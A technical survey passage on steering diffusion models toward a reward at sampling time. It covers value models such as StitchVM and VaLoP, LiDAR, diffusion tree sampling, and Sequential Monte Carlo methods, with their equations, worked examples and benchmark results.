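A *value model* predicts the score from the noisy image, without first producing a finished picture. Training one from scratch to match a good reward model would take a lot of data. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) avoids needing most of that data by joining parts of two existing networks into one, called StitchVM. It connects the early layers of a diffusion network, which already extract useful features from noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model, which already turn features into scores.

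To find the best joint, a search tries many pairs of layers. For each pair, a least-squares fit finds the linear map that best turns the diffusion network's features of a noisy picture into the reward model's features of the clean original. The pair with the smallest error wins. A short training run then adjusts the joint and the reward layers while the diffusion layers stay fixed. It adds noise to dataset images and minimises the average of

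(V_θ(x_t) − r(x_0))²,

where V_θ is the stitched model's prediction and r(x_0) is the original reward model's score for the clean picture. Minimising squared error again yields an average, so the model learns the expected reward instead of the soft value. The developers chose this target because it made training more stable.

The search and training together took 7 to 10 hours on one high-end GH200 processor for 512×512 images, and 24 to 32 hours for 1024×1024. Each new pairing of generator and reward model needs its own run.

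The stitched models lost little accuracy at moderate noise. On one benchmark, the original HPSv3, a predictor of human preferences, picked the picture that people preferred in 85.5% of pairs. The stitched version, given noisy copies of the pictures, did so in 84.5% of pairs when the copies were half noise, 80.9% at three quarters and 75.7% at nine tenths. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a picture that is nine-tenths noise could have come from many different originals.

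For guidance, the main benefit was using less time and memory. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using StitchVM's gradient instead of the DPS gradient reduced the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 gigabytes. It also raised the target score, HPSv2, from 0.335 to 0.348.

In a particle method with four particles on the same model, StitchVM raised ImageReward, a preference score that the steering did not use, from 0.93 to 1.10. On FLUX.1-dev the gain was only 0.01. The StitchVM version also drew several candidate next steps for each particle, which was practical because its scores took little compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecast accuracy.

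Kim points out an error that would remain even with perfect training. StitchVM learns from dataset images, while guidance needs the expected reward over the generator's own outputs for a given prompt. This hardly matters near the end of a run, because x_t almost determines the picture. Near pure noise, x_t contains little information about the final picture, so the prediction mostly reflects what is typical of the dataset. The diffusion layers also receive an empty prompt during training, so the value model treats an early state that will become a night-time street much like one that will become an average photograph.

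If p is the distribution of the generator's outputs, q that of the training images, and rewards lie between −B and B, the average error in the predicted value is at most B√(2Δ_t), where

Δ_t = KL(p‖q) − KL(p_t‖q_t),

and p_t and q_t are the same two distributions after noising to level t. Noise makes the two more alike, so the second term shrinks and Δ_t grows from zero for finished pictures to the full KL(p‖q) at pure noise.

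In Kim's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance with StitchVM reached an HPSv2 score of 0.366, slightly above DPS. But it lowered the GenEval score from 0.694 to 0.647, while DPS raised it to 0.711. Misjudging early decisions about composition could cause this drop, although the test does not establish the cause. Training on the generator's own outputs would remove the mismatch, but it requires generating them first. Each output also provides only one random ending as a target, so the training signal is noisiest where the endings vary most.

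### Reading the value at a less noisy state

Since value models are more accurate at lower noise, Kim's method, VaLoP, looks a short way ahead before consulting one. In the flow models it uses, t is the share of noise in the mixture and runs from 1 to 0. One deterministic step takes x_t to a lower noise level s:

x_s = (s/t) · x_t + (1 − s/t) · x̂_0.

VaLoP computes the value model's gradient at x_s, then uses the generator's derivative to convert it into a gradient at x_t. The conversion is necessary because guidance changes x_t, and the resulting change in x_s depends on the generator.

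Lowering the ratio s/t reduces the mismatch between training data and generator but increases the error from scoring an average. At a ratio of 1, there is no lookahead, and the method is ordinary guidance with a value model. At 0, the lookahead state is the denoised average itself, and the method becomes DPS if the value model agrees with the reward on clean pictures.

Two preference scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, peaked at ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 and fell towards both ends. Kim chose 0.6. In a one-seed comparison, HPSv2 was 0.358 without lookahead, 0.365 with lookahead but without backpropagating the gradient, and 0.382 with both, so most of the gain came from backpropagation.

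VaLoP beat both DPS and StitchVM on the target reward in all nine combinations of three image models and three rewards. It also raised GenEval in the HPSv2 test above to 0.726. Computing the derivative through the generator brings the running time to 30.4 seconds per image, nearly twice that of StitchVM. A faster version trains a small network to predict the correction and takes 15.4 seconds. The correction depends on the generator, so one network can be used for several rewards.

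The fast version also helped with robot control, where the generator produces short sequences of movements and a learned critic scores them. Average success on the LIBERO tasks rose from 61.4% to 67.0%, compared with 65.7% for the best competing methods. Like StitchVM, VaLoP still estimates the expected reward.

### Reweighting a pool of finished pictures

Kim and colleagues work in the opposite direction with a method called LiDAR. It first generates a pool of finished pictures for the prompt, and then asks which of them x_t could be a noisy version of. By Bayes' rule,

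p(x_0 | x_t) = p(x_0) · p(x_t | x_0) / p(x_t).

Putting this into the average that defines the soft value gives

E[exp(λr(x_0)) | x_t] = E_p[p(x_t | x_0) · exp(λr(x_0))] / E_p[p(x_t | x_0)],

where E_p averages over finished pictures that the model generates from scratch. The factor p(x_t | x_0) is the bell curve of the noising process, which has a simple formula. No network has to process x_t.

With pool pictures x_1 to x_n and rewards r_1 to r_n, the estimate becomes

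V̂(x_t) = (1/λ) log Σ w_i exp(λr_i), where w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − α_t x_i‖² / (2σ_t²))

and the weights w_i sum to one. Its gradient also has a closed form:

λ∇V̂(x_t) = (α_t/σ_t²) · Σ (w_i^r − w_i) x_i,

where w_i^r are the same weights after multiplying each by exp(λr_i) and rescaling them to sum to one. Guidance therefore pulls x_t towards pool pictures that gain weight once the reward counts, and pushes it away from those that lose weight. The reward procedure can be anything that returns a number, since nothing has to differentiate it.

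Almost all of LiDAR's added computation goes into building the pool, and rough drafts are enough. Fifty drafts of five steps each take 250 network passes per prompt, and later judgments only require comparing distances. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the time for four images from 7.1 to 13.4 seconds and the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.478. DATE, a recent gradient method, took 32.9 seconds and reached 0.438. On the larger SDXL model, LiDAR matched DATE's best GenEval score 9.5 times faster. Even three drafts of three steps each raised the Stable Diffusion 1.5 score to 0.439, with about 5% more time.

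The identity is exact when the generator's random steps correctly reverse the noising process, but a small pool of rough drafts introduces errors. Drafts from a short run differ systematically from the model's real outputs, and fifty of them cover few of the possible pictures. As σ_t shrinks, the nearest draft gets nearly all the weight, whether or not it resembles what x_t will become. The two sets of weights then match, so the guidance fades out. The method should therefore be better at steering composition than fine detail.

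Kim and colleagues also set λ to 5,000 and adjust the guidance strength with a separate factor. At that λ, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a draft's weight by e^50, so the guidance mostly pulls towards the best nearby draft rather than sampling from a gently tilted distribution. On FLUX, doubling the pool from 50 to 100 drafts raised the target reward from 1.11 to 1.20 while GenEval stayed at 0.67, so a larger pool may eventually improve only the target reward.

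### Passing rewards back through a tree

All these methods leave earlier judgments as they were, even after a finished output shows them to be wrong. Diffusion Tree Sampling, the method of Jain and colleagues, keeps every partial result in a tree and revises its estimates as rewards come in. Each node is an unfinished output, and its branches are different next steps from it. The method repeats four phases:

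1. *Selection*: starting at the root, move from node to node, choosing each branch with a probability proportional to exp(λV̂).
2. *Expansion*: on reaching a node that still has room for more branches, add one by taking an ordinary random step of the model. Nodes with more visits may have more branches.
3. *Rollout*: finish the output from there, adding the whole path to the tree.
4. *Backup*: score the finished output and update every node on the path with the soft Bellman recursion, which averages exp(λV̂) over a node's branches.

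States A and B show how this lets a good branch recover from an unlucky first rollout. Suppose the first rollout from A ends at 0 and the one from B at 1.2. At λ = 2, selection then visits A only about 8% of the time. If the next rollout from A ends at 2, A's estimate rises to 1.66, and selection visits it about 72% of the time, as exact steering would.

Jain and colleagues prove that, if the reward is bounded, the distribution of the tree's finished outputs converges to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The bias from the logarithm disappears in that limit because the number of endings at each node keeps growing. In the two-dimensional tests, with the same amount of computation, the tree's value estimates had lower bias and variance than either the denoised estimate or a single rollout.

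On small images of a chosen class (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), the tree came as close to the true distribution as the best competing method, with up to ten times less computation. A greedy variant searches for a single good output by following the most promising branch, with a bonus for exploring rarely visited ones. It matched best-of-N with up to five times less computation on text-to-image prompts and on short texts from a diffusion language model. When the reward was a predictor of beauty, a particle method scored higher than the greedy tree, but its pictures were visibly over-optimised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the tree is less prone to this because a soft value depends on how probable good endings are, so a very rare high-scoring ending adds little.

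The tree is worth building when someone wants many outputs for the same prompt and reward, or has a large compute budget for one output. Sampling from a finished tree needs no further network passes, although samples start to repeat when they far outnumber the endings in the tree. A new reward requires new value estimates. Each iteration also depends on earlier ones, so the method is harder to run in parallel than independent sampling.

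### Choosing a forecast

The best choice depends on what stays the same between uses. A service that applies one reward to millions of prompts can spread the compute for training a value model over all of them. A flow map suits rewards that change often, because its training doesn't involve the reward. A pool or a tree makes more sense when the user wants many outputs from a single prompt. The compute figures in the table include passes through the generator but not the reward model.

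| Method | Main bias | Variance | Cost per judgment | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised estimate | Large when endings differ and the reward is nonlinear | No sampling noise | 1 pass | None |
| K full rollouts | Too low because of the logarithm; shrinks as K grows | High when good endings are rare | K times the remaining steps | None |
| Flow map, one ending | Ignores the spread of endings | No sampling noise | 1 to 4 passes | Distillation; about 32 GPU-hours for FLUX.1-dev |
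| Stochastic flow map, K endings | As for rollouts, plus distillation error | As for rollouts | K passes | Distillation |
| StitchVM | Expected reward only; dataset mismatch at high noise | No sampling noise | Part of a pass | 7 to 32 GPU-hours per reward and generator |
| VaLoP | Less mismatch, some error from averaging | No sampling noise | 1 pass plus a derivative through the generator | A value model; the fast version adds a small network |
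| LiDAR | Rough drafts and gaps in the pool | Falls as the pool grows | Almost nothing after about 250 passes per prompt | None |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | Vanishes as the tree grows | Falls with more visits | Up to one rollout per iteration, shared by all nodes on the path | None |

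## Correcting a wrong forecast by weighting and resampling

Every practical forecast of an output's ending is somewhat wrong, and guidance has no step that corrects the errors. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects them by generating several outputs, called particles, in parallel and tracking how much the forecast has boosted each one. It removes that boost at the end, when the reward procedure can score the finished outputs. With enough particles, the results follow the reward-tilted distribution even if the intermediate forecasts were poor.

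### Propose, weight, resample

Besides the model, SMC needs a *twisting function* ψ(s) and a *proposal* q(s′ | s). The twisting function gives each unfinished output s a positive estimate of its future reward. The proposal is the rule for drawing the next step, s′, and can be the model's ordinary step, p(s′ | s), or a guided one.

The algorithm draws K starting points x_T from the model, resamples them in proportion to ψ(x_T), and then repeats three operations until the outputs are finished:

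1. *Propose*: extend each particle by one step drawn from q.
2. *Weight*: give each particle the weight w = [p(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s)] · [ψ(s′) / ψ(s)].
3. *Resample*: draw K new particles from the old ones, with replacement, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. Then set all the weights equal again.

The first ratio in the weight corrects for the proposal. If guidance made a step three times as likely as it was under the model, the particle's weight is multiplied by one third. The second ratio accounts for the change in the forecast, so a particle whose forecast has just doubled gets, on average, twice as many copies as one whose forecast has stayed the same.

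### Where twisting functions come from

Statisticians developed SMC to estimate a hidden quantity from a series of noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. In that setting they call it a particle filter. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, moves each particle by the ordinary dynamics and weights it by how well it fits the newest reading. It doesn't use later readings, so it may copy particles that the next reading rules out.

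Whiteley and Lee, in *Twisted particle filters* (2012), added a function ψ that takes future readings into account. At each step, their algorithm moves one randomly chosen particle by a rule that favours high ψ and moves the others by the ordinary rule. This resembles an older technique for studying branching processes, as *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (2015) points out. *The iterated auxiliary particle filter* (2015) instead twists the underlying model, which affects every particle. It shows that the filter's estimate of the normalising constant is unbiased for any positive ψ of this kind. The iterated filter learns its twisting functions by regression, working backwards from the end, as *Twisted Block Particle Filters* (2026) describes.

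For a generative model, the reward of the finished output serves as the only observation, so the best twisting function is the exponentiated soft value, ψ*(s) = exp(λV(s)).

If the proposal is also the exact steering rule, q(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · exp(λV(s′)) / exp(λV(s)), the two ratios in the weight are inverses, so w = 1 at every step and resampling is unnecessary. As shown earlier, a single run is then an exact sample from the reward-tilted distribution if the steering also covers the initial noise.

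Both parts are necessary. If the filter uses the ideal ψ with ordinary proposals, the weights still vary, because the model's next step may lead somewhere better or worse than average. *Guidance for twisted particle filter* (2024) notes that the ideal filter estimates the normalising constant with zero variance, but that nobody can run it in practice.

### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, used the cheapest forecast, the denoised estimate, as the twist:

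ψ(x_t) = exp(λr(x̂_0)), where x̂_0 is the denoised estimate at x_t.

Their paper deals with conditioning, so exp(λr) is the probability of a label or a measurement given the finished output. The proposal is a step guided by the gradient of log ψ. With one particle, this Twisted Diffusion Sampler is the same as guidance through the denoised average. With more particles, it can use the weights

w = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · ψ(x_{t−1}) / [q(x_{t−1} | x_t) · ψ(x_t)].

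To see what the weights achieve, take one complete run and multiply together the probability of proposing it and all its weights. Each q cancels, leaving the model's own probability of the run. The twists form a chain:

ψ(x_T) · [ψ(x_{T−1}) / ψ(x_T)] · … · [ψ(x_0) / ψ(x_1)] = ψ(x_0).

The intermediate forecasts cancel, as the soft values did in exact steering, so only the last one remains. At t = 0 there is no noise left, so the estimate x̂_0 is the output itself and ψ(x_0) equals exp(λr(x_0)). The run's original probability is therefore multiplied by exp(λr(x_0)), which gives the reward-tilted distribution up to a constant. If an early forecast is ten times too high, the particle gets ten times too much weight at that step and loses the same factor later.

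This accounting works even for random forecasts, such as averages over a few rollouts, as long as the method stores each value and later divides by that same value instead of computing a new one. (*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), a standard tutorial, has a chapter on random weights.)

### A forecast with its numbers swapped

An extreme case shows what the correction can and cannot fix. Suppose the model reaches two new early states, A and B, equally often. Outputs from A pass a test with probability 0.1, and outputs from B pass with probability 0.4. Without steering, 25% of all outputs pass, and 80% of the passing outputs come from B. The goal is to sample only passing outputs, in the same proportions as they occur without steering.

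Now suppose a forecast swaps the two numbers, giving A 0.4 and B 0.1. A method resamples once at this early stage, in proportion to the forecast, and then lets the model finish normally. It sends 80% of runs through A and 20% through B, so the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is lower than without steering. B's share of the passing outputs also falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

SMC gives each finished output a final weight of 1/forecast if it passes and zero if it fails. Passing outputs from A get a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and those from B get 1/0.1 = 10. B's share of the total weight is 0.08 × 10 / (0.08 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 10) = 0.8, which is the correct share.

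| | No forecast | Swapped forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that go through B | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Outputs that pass | 25% | 16% | 34% |
| B's share of passing outputs, without final weights | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| B's share with final weights | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last column shows that even a correct forecast needs the final division. Without it, B's better prospects count twice, once during resampling and once when the outputs are tested.

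The weights correct the proportions but don't recover the wasted computation. Out of 1,000 runs with the swapped forecast, 160 pass instead of 250, and each of the 80 from B has to count as much as four from A. *Twisting the Alive Particle Filter* (2013) reports a similar result in numerical tests, where twisting was sometimes not worthwhile when the twist was far from the ideal one.

The correction also can only reweight particles that survive resampling. With two particles in each state, the swapped forecast leaves none in B 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the final weights cannot restore B. A forecast of exactly zero for B would eliminate it every time, however many particles there were, so twisting functions have to be positive.

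### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that, as the number of particles goes to infinity, the weighted outputs converge to the target distribution. The proof assumes nothing about the accuracy of the forecasts, but it does have four conditions:

- The last twist equals the true probability, or exp(λr) in terms of rewards.
- The first twist, and the ratio of each twist to the one before it, are positive and bounded.
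- The logarithm of each earlier twist is continuous in x_t and has bounded gradients.
- The proposal adds more noise than the model's own step.

Wu and colleagues consider the condition on gradients the strongest, because a denoising network can change sharply when little noise remains. Their experiments violate the last condition by using the same amount of noise as the model. They expect the result to hold anyway, and say they included the condition so they could use an existing proof.

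In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the squared error of the sampler's estimated mean fell in proportion to 1/K. Guidance had a substantial error that did not shrink with more samples. On MNIST, most of the guided images for the digit 7 did not look like a 7, while the sampler with 64 particles was almost always right. The same classifier steered and judged the digits, which inflates the score of every method that follows it closely. A version that kept the guided proposals and the final weights but never resampled did about as well with the same number of particles. So weighting seems to have mattered more than resampling on this fairly easy task.

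With finitely many particles, the outputs remain biased. Corenflos, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging*, remove this bias by repeating the filter instead of adding particles. Their method adds noise to a finished sample step by step, then runs a particle filter back down, keeping the old sample's path as one of the particles. It picks a new sample from the result and repeats the process. In the long run, the samples follow the right distribution even with a few particles, though early rounds may still depend on the starting sample. Each round takes about as much compute as one ordinary filter.

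A second limit is that the theorem concerns the distribution the network has learned, which may differ from the real one. Neither more particles nor more repetitions can correct this difference. If a model draws six-fingered hands and the reward procedure doesn't detect the error, exact sampling will reproduce them at the rate given by the tilted distribution. Corenflos and colleagues state that they assume the trained model is correct.

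Wu and colleagues' protein experiments probably show this limit. The task was to design a protein backbone around a given functional fragment, or motif. They steered FrameDiff, which was not trained for this task, with eight particles and compared it with RFdiffusion, which was. The motif could sit in many places, so they averaged the twist over 100,000 combinations of position and rotation. All the combinations used the same denoised estimate, which kept the extra computation small. In an initial test on one problem, the success rate was zero when they fixed either the position or the rotation.

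Steered FrameDiff and RFdiffusion each had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 benchmark problems, and both failed completely on the other two. Steered FrameDiff did better on 9 problems and worse on 3 for proteins under 100 residues, but better on only 2 and worse on 8 for longer ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that FrameDiff itself causes the weaker results on longer proteins, because the long backbones it generates are less often designable. RFdiffusion can also use information about the fragment's amino-acid sequence, which FrameDiff can't.

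### Feynman–Kac steering

The chain of twists is only one way to make the intermediate weights cancel. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, allow any positive factors G_T, …, G_0, called *potentials*, whose product over a run satisfies

G_T · G_{T−1} · … · G_0 = exp(λr(x_0)).

Feynman–Kac steering is named after the mathematical framework of weighted random paths that it uses. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the potential by p/q, which corrects for the proposal, and then resamples. In the image experiments, the proposal is usually the model's ordinary step, so the method needs no gradients and works with any reward procedure.

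Let r̂(x_t) be the forecast reward, usually the reward of the denoised estimate. Singhal and colleagues study three potentials:

- *Difference*: G_t = exp(λ(r̂(x_t) − r̂(x_{t+1}))). This rewards improvement since the last step and matches the ratio of twists in the Twisted Diffusion Sampler.
- *Max*: G_t = exp(λ · the highest r̂ so far). This rewards a particle for the best forecast it has had.
- *Sum*: G_t = exp(λ · the total of all r̂ so far). This rewards a record of good forecasts.

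For the max and sum potentials, the last factor G_0 is exp(λr(x_0)) divided by the product of the earlier factors, which enforces the product condition. The difference potential satisfies the condition automatically if the first factor is exp(λr̂(x_T)). Singhal and colleagues set that factor to 1, which is exact only when all particles start with the same forecast, as should be roughly true at pure noise.

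All three have the same product but distribute it differently over time. Suppose λ = 1 and particles P and Q both end with a reward of 2. P's forecasts at two checkpoints are 2 and 2, and Q's are 0 and 1.

| Potential | P: first, second, final | Q: first, second, final | P's advantage before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 7.4, 1, 1 | 1, 2.7, 2.7 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Max | 7.4, 7.4, 0.14 | 1, 2.7, 2.7 | 20 to 1 |
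| Sum | 7.4, 54.6, 0.018 | 1, 2.7, 2.7 | 148 to 1 |

The max and sum potentials count P's good forecasts repeatedly, and the final factor removes the excess. This does no harm with infinitely many particles, but with only four, resampling has probably dropped Q before the final factor can correct the weights.

The difference potential has a weakness of its own when the reward has a ceiling. A particle that reaches the ceiling early earns no more credit and can lose out to others that are still improving. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is why the max potential worked best in their image tests, where the reward was at most 2. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles, the average GenEval score was 0.616 with the max potential, 0.578 with the difference and 0.569 with the sum. The max potential also gave less varied images.

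Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering* when they steered RFdiffusion towards proteins that bind to a target. The max and sum potentials reached high rewards but quickly reduced the variety of sequences, while the difference potential kept a steadier balance between the two.

*Interval resampling* uses the forecasts to resample at only a few steps. It sets the potential to 1 at the others, which still satisfies the product condition. Singhal and colleagues' main image tests used 100 denoising steps and resampled when 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 remained. One denoising step changes an image very little, so frequent resampling adds few new differences to select on. Longer intervals give copies time to diverge and require fewer calls to the reward model.

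In the protein experiments, Hartman and colleagues also got higher final rewards by delaying the first resampling until the noisiest stage was over, probably because early forecasts were unreliable and made the particles converge too soon. Their reward procedure involves a random choice of amino-acid sequence, so they scored each unfinished protein several times and averaged the scores, which raised the final rewards without reducing variety. In theory, the weights would have corrected the noisier forecasts anyway given enough particles, so both findings show that a practical number of particles is far from the limit in the theorem.

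Steering raised the share of binders that met a computational standard for designability by 89.5%. That increase is relative to unsteered generation, not to best-of-N with the same amount of compute.

The same kind of weighting can correct errors unrelated to rewards. For example, a user may want outputs that are likely under both of two diffusion models, but adding the models' denoising directions gives the wrong distribution. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) derives the weights for a very general class of combinations, including mixtures and ratios of models, with an optional reward. The weighted particles closely matched the known correct distribution for bell-curve models, and the method also worked on models of handwritten digits.

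### Image results against best-of-4

Singhal and colleagues steered four versions of Stable Diffusion with four particles, the max potential and λ = 10. They used ImageReward as the reward and GenEval as a separate test. For each method, they reported the highest-reward image out of four.

| Model | Unsteered | Best-of-4 | Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
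| SD v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SD v2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering beat best-of-4 on every model, but only by 0.003 to 0.022. Best-of-4, which never judges an unfinished image, achieved 77% to 97% of the total gain. The advantage of steering was clearer on ImageReward itself, where it raised the score on SD v2.1 from 0.888 to 1.006. On HPS, another predictor of human preferences, best-of-4 scored slightly higher for SD v1.5 (0.265 against 0.263).

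Steered and independent sampling used the same number of particles, but their running times differed slightly. Four steered images took 17.4 seconds on SD v2.1, compared with 15.6 seconds for four independent ones. For SDXL, the difference was about 3%.

In one of the paper's headline results, a steered SD v2.1 with 0.8 billion parameters beat a fine-tuned SDXL with 2.6 billion, which scored 0.581. Best-of-4 on SD v2.1 also beat the fine-tuned SDXL comfortably, so the result is mostly evidence for generating several images and choosing among them, and only slight evidence for choosing before they are finished.

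A better forecast made more difference than a better potential. In a test that steered a model towards one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average probability of that class was 0.59 with the denoised estimate and the difference potential, the same choices as in the Twisted Diffusion Sampler. Changing to the max potential raised it to 0.65. Keeping the difference potential but using a classifier trained on noisy images raised it to 0.88. The proposals also used gradients, so the better classifier improved both the proposals and the weights.

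Returning only the image with the highest reward also changes the distribution the method samples from. Suppose the reward-tilted distribution gives rewards of 0 and 1 equal probability. The best of four independent draws has a reward of 1 about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw. Adding particles makes this worse, since the best of a very large number is the highest-reward output the model can produce, whatever the value of λ. To sample the target, a user has to pick one of the final particles at random, with probability proportional to its final weight. Taking the top image is reasonable for someone who wants a single good picture, but the convergence theorem no longer applies to the result.

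### When the output has no average

The denoised estimate requires averaging pictures. Text and DNA sequences can't be averaged this way because nothing lies halfway between two words. Discrete diffusion models for such data often start from a sequence of blanks and fill in some positions at each step. SMC works for these models too, but it needs a twist that doesn't rely on an average.

The usual substitute is to average exp(λr) over several sequences drawn from the network's predictions, as described earlier. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found on a protein task that drawing more sequences per forecast gave higher rewards but increased the running time in proportion. The added time is a serious obstacle when the reward procedure is a slow simulation.

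They therefore train a network to predict the twist directly, which adds less than 5% to the computation needed for one pass through the generator. High-reward samples are rare among the model's ordinary outputs, so a network fitted to those outputs by regression is least accurate where steering most depends on it. They instead train the network to raise its predicted twist on samples from an approximation of the tilted distribution and lower it on samples that the current twist weights heavily. They can reuse each finished high-reward sequence many times, because adding blanks to it at random gives a training example for any stage of generation. At equal running time, this method beat the others they tested on DNA, proteins and text.

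A good proposal is also hard to compute, because the best one would require scoring every possible next sequence, and the gradient used to guide images is not defined for discrete symbols. *Test-Time Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Pani, Ou and Li, 2025) treats the symbols as continuous to compute an approximate gradient, then uses the weights to correct the approximation. In a test on small black-and-white images of digits, this method produced varied and correct images of a 4 with 20 particles. Ordinary proposals left some wrong digits among the particles, and approximate guidance without weights corrupted most of the images.

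*Nested SMC* needs no gradient. *Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2015) introduced the general idea of running a small sampler inside each step of a larger one. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to diffusion language models as follows:

1. For each particle s, draw M candidate next steps from the model.
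2. Give each candidate s′ an inner weight of ψ(s′)/ψ(s).
3. Choose one candidate with a probability proportional to its inner weight.
4. Give the particle an outer weight equal to the average of the M inner weights, and use the outer weights for resampling.

The outer weight is necessary because the best-looking candidate from a poor set should count for less than the best-looking candidate from a good one. *High-dimensional Filtering using Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2016) calls a sample and its weight "properly weighted" if together they give the right averages. A *fully adapted* version computes the outer weights before it resamples, so a promising particle can pass on several different candidates instead of several copies of itself.

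Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also point out an error in the nested SMC algorithm in Uehara and colleagues' 2025 tutorial. The algorithm weights by ψ(s′) without dividing by ψ(s), so the intermediate forecasts don't cancel and the outputs stay biased even with infinitely many particles. In the example with the test, this mistake leaves B with 94% of the passing outputs when the forecast is correct and 50% when it is swapped.

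They measured steering towards fluent text by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text higher probability. With four particles and eight candidates for each, nested SMC reached 42.3 and the fully adapted version 42.9. They list 49.0 for ordinary SMC, 55.5 for best-of-N and 85.3 for the unsteered model. These gaps need some caution, because the same language model supplied the reward and measured the perplexity. The three baseline figures are identical to those in Singhal and colleagues' paper, where the generator took 1,000 steps instead of 50, so different settings may explain part of the improvement. The compute budget also includes only passes through the generator, although nested SMC has eight times as many candidates to score.

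Their other tests suggest that extra computation is best used to add particles. Improving the forecasts helped second most, and the benefit of adding candidates levelled off quickly.

In a standard masked diffusion model, a position never changes once the model has filled it in, so the model can't correct early mistakes. Pani and colleagues therefore had to tune their method carefully. They multiply the forecast reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during generation, so that unreliable early forecasts count for less and the last twist still equals the true reward. If the factor rose too slowly, the particles had already turned into the wrong digit before steering had much effect. If it rose too fast, they were steering by forecasts that were still inaccurate. Models that can revise earlier choices avoided the problem.

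## When too few candidates survive

The guarantees for Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) hold as the number of particles goes to infinity, but experiments on images and text usually use between four and a few dozen. A population that small can fail in two ways, and the usual fix for the first causes the second.

### Uneven weights and lost ancestry

In *weight degeneracy*, one or two particles carry nearly all the weight, and the others use computation but contribute almost nothing. The standard measure is the *effective sample size*,

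ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over the particles' weights w. With K particles, it equals K when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

Suppose four particles have forecast rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and each has a weight of exp(λr):

| λ | Best particle's share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.49 |
| 2 | 57% | 2.52 |
| 5 | 89% | 1.24 |
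| 10 | 99% | 1.02 |

At λ = 10, the value in Singhal and colleagues' image tests, four particles are worth little more than one.

Resampling evens out the weights by copying particles, so the effective sample size goes back to 4. But at λ = 10, all four new particles are copies of the same old one 97% of the time. This second failure is called *loss of ancestry* or particle impoverishment. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't detect this failure. It also doesn't detect when all the particles have the same forecast and are on course to produce the wrong kind of output.

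Copies can drift apart again because each receives its own random noise in later steps. In an image model, copies made at high noise may still become very different pictures, so losing candidates early can do little harm. Once the composition is settled, copies differ only in details. Copies of a half-written text share every word written so far.

Lineages can also die out by chance. Multinomial resampling draws each new particle independently, so one of four equally weighted particles has a 32% chance of leaving no copy. After five such rounds, two surviving particles have a 24% chance of descending from different starting particles.

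*Systematic resampling* reduces this accidental loss. It lays the weights end to end on a line and places K evenly spaced pointers along it, with one random number setting their offset. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, prefer this method because each particle's number of copies stays close to K times its share of the weight. If all the weights are equal, every particle gets exactly one copy.

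### When the final weights come too late

In the earlier example, outputs from state A pass a test with probability 0.1 and outputs from state B with probability 0.4, but the forecast swaps these two probabilities. With infinitely many particles, the final weights correct the error.

With four particles, two in each state, the A particles have 80% of the weight. Multinomial resampling therefore eliminates B permanently with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. With the correct forecast, that probability is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

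Larger populations reduce this risk quickly. If half the particles start in each state, the swapped forecast eliminates B 17% of the time with eight particles, 2.8% with 16 and 0.08% with 32.

The error also makes it less likely that any output passes. Half of the four-particle runs with the swapped forecast end with no passing output, compared with 29% if the particles finish without resampling and 19% with the correct forecast. The proportions are still correct when averaged over many runs, with each run's total weight taken into account, because B gets a large weight in the runs where it survives, but this is little help to someone who makes only one run.

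Systematic resampling does not reliably fix this. It eliminates B only 20% of the time if the two B particles are next to each other in the list, but 60% of the time if the A and B particles alternate, because the evenly spaced pointers then hit either both B particles or neither.

### What more particles cannot fix

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, derive an upper bound that separates the errors due to a small population from the others. In simplified form, it is

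error ≤ C/√K + (starting error) + Σ F_k · (a_k√h + b_k·n_k + c_k·g_k).

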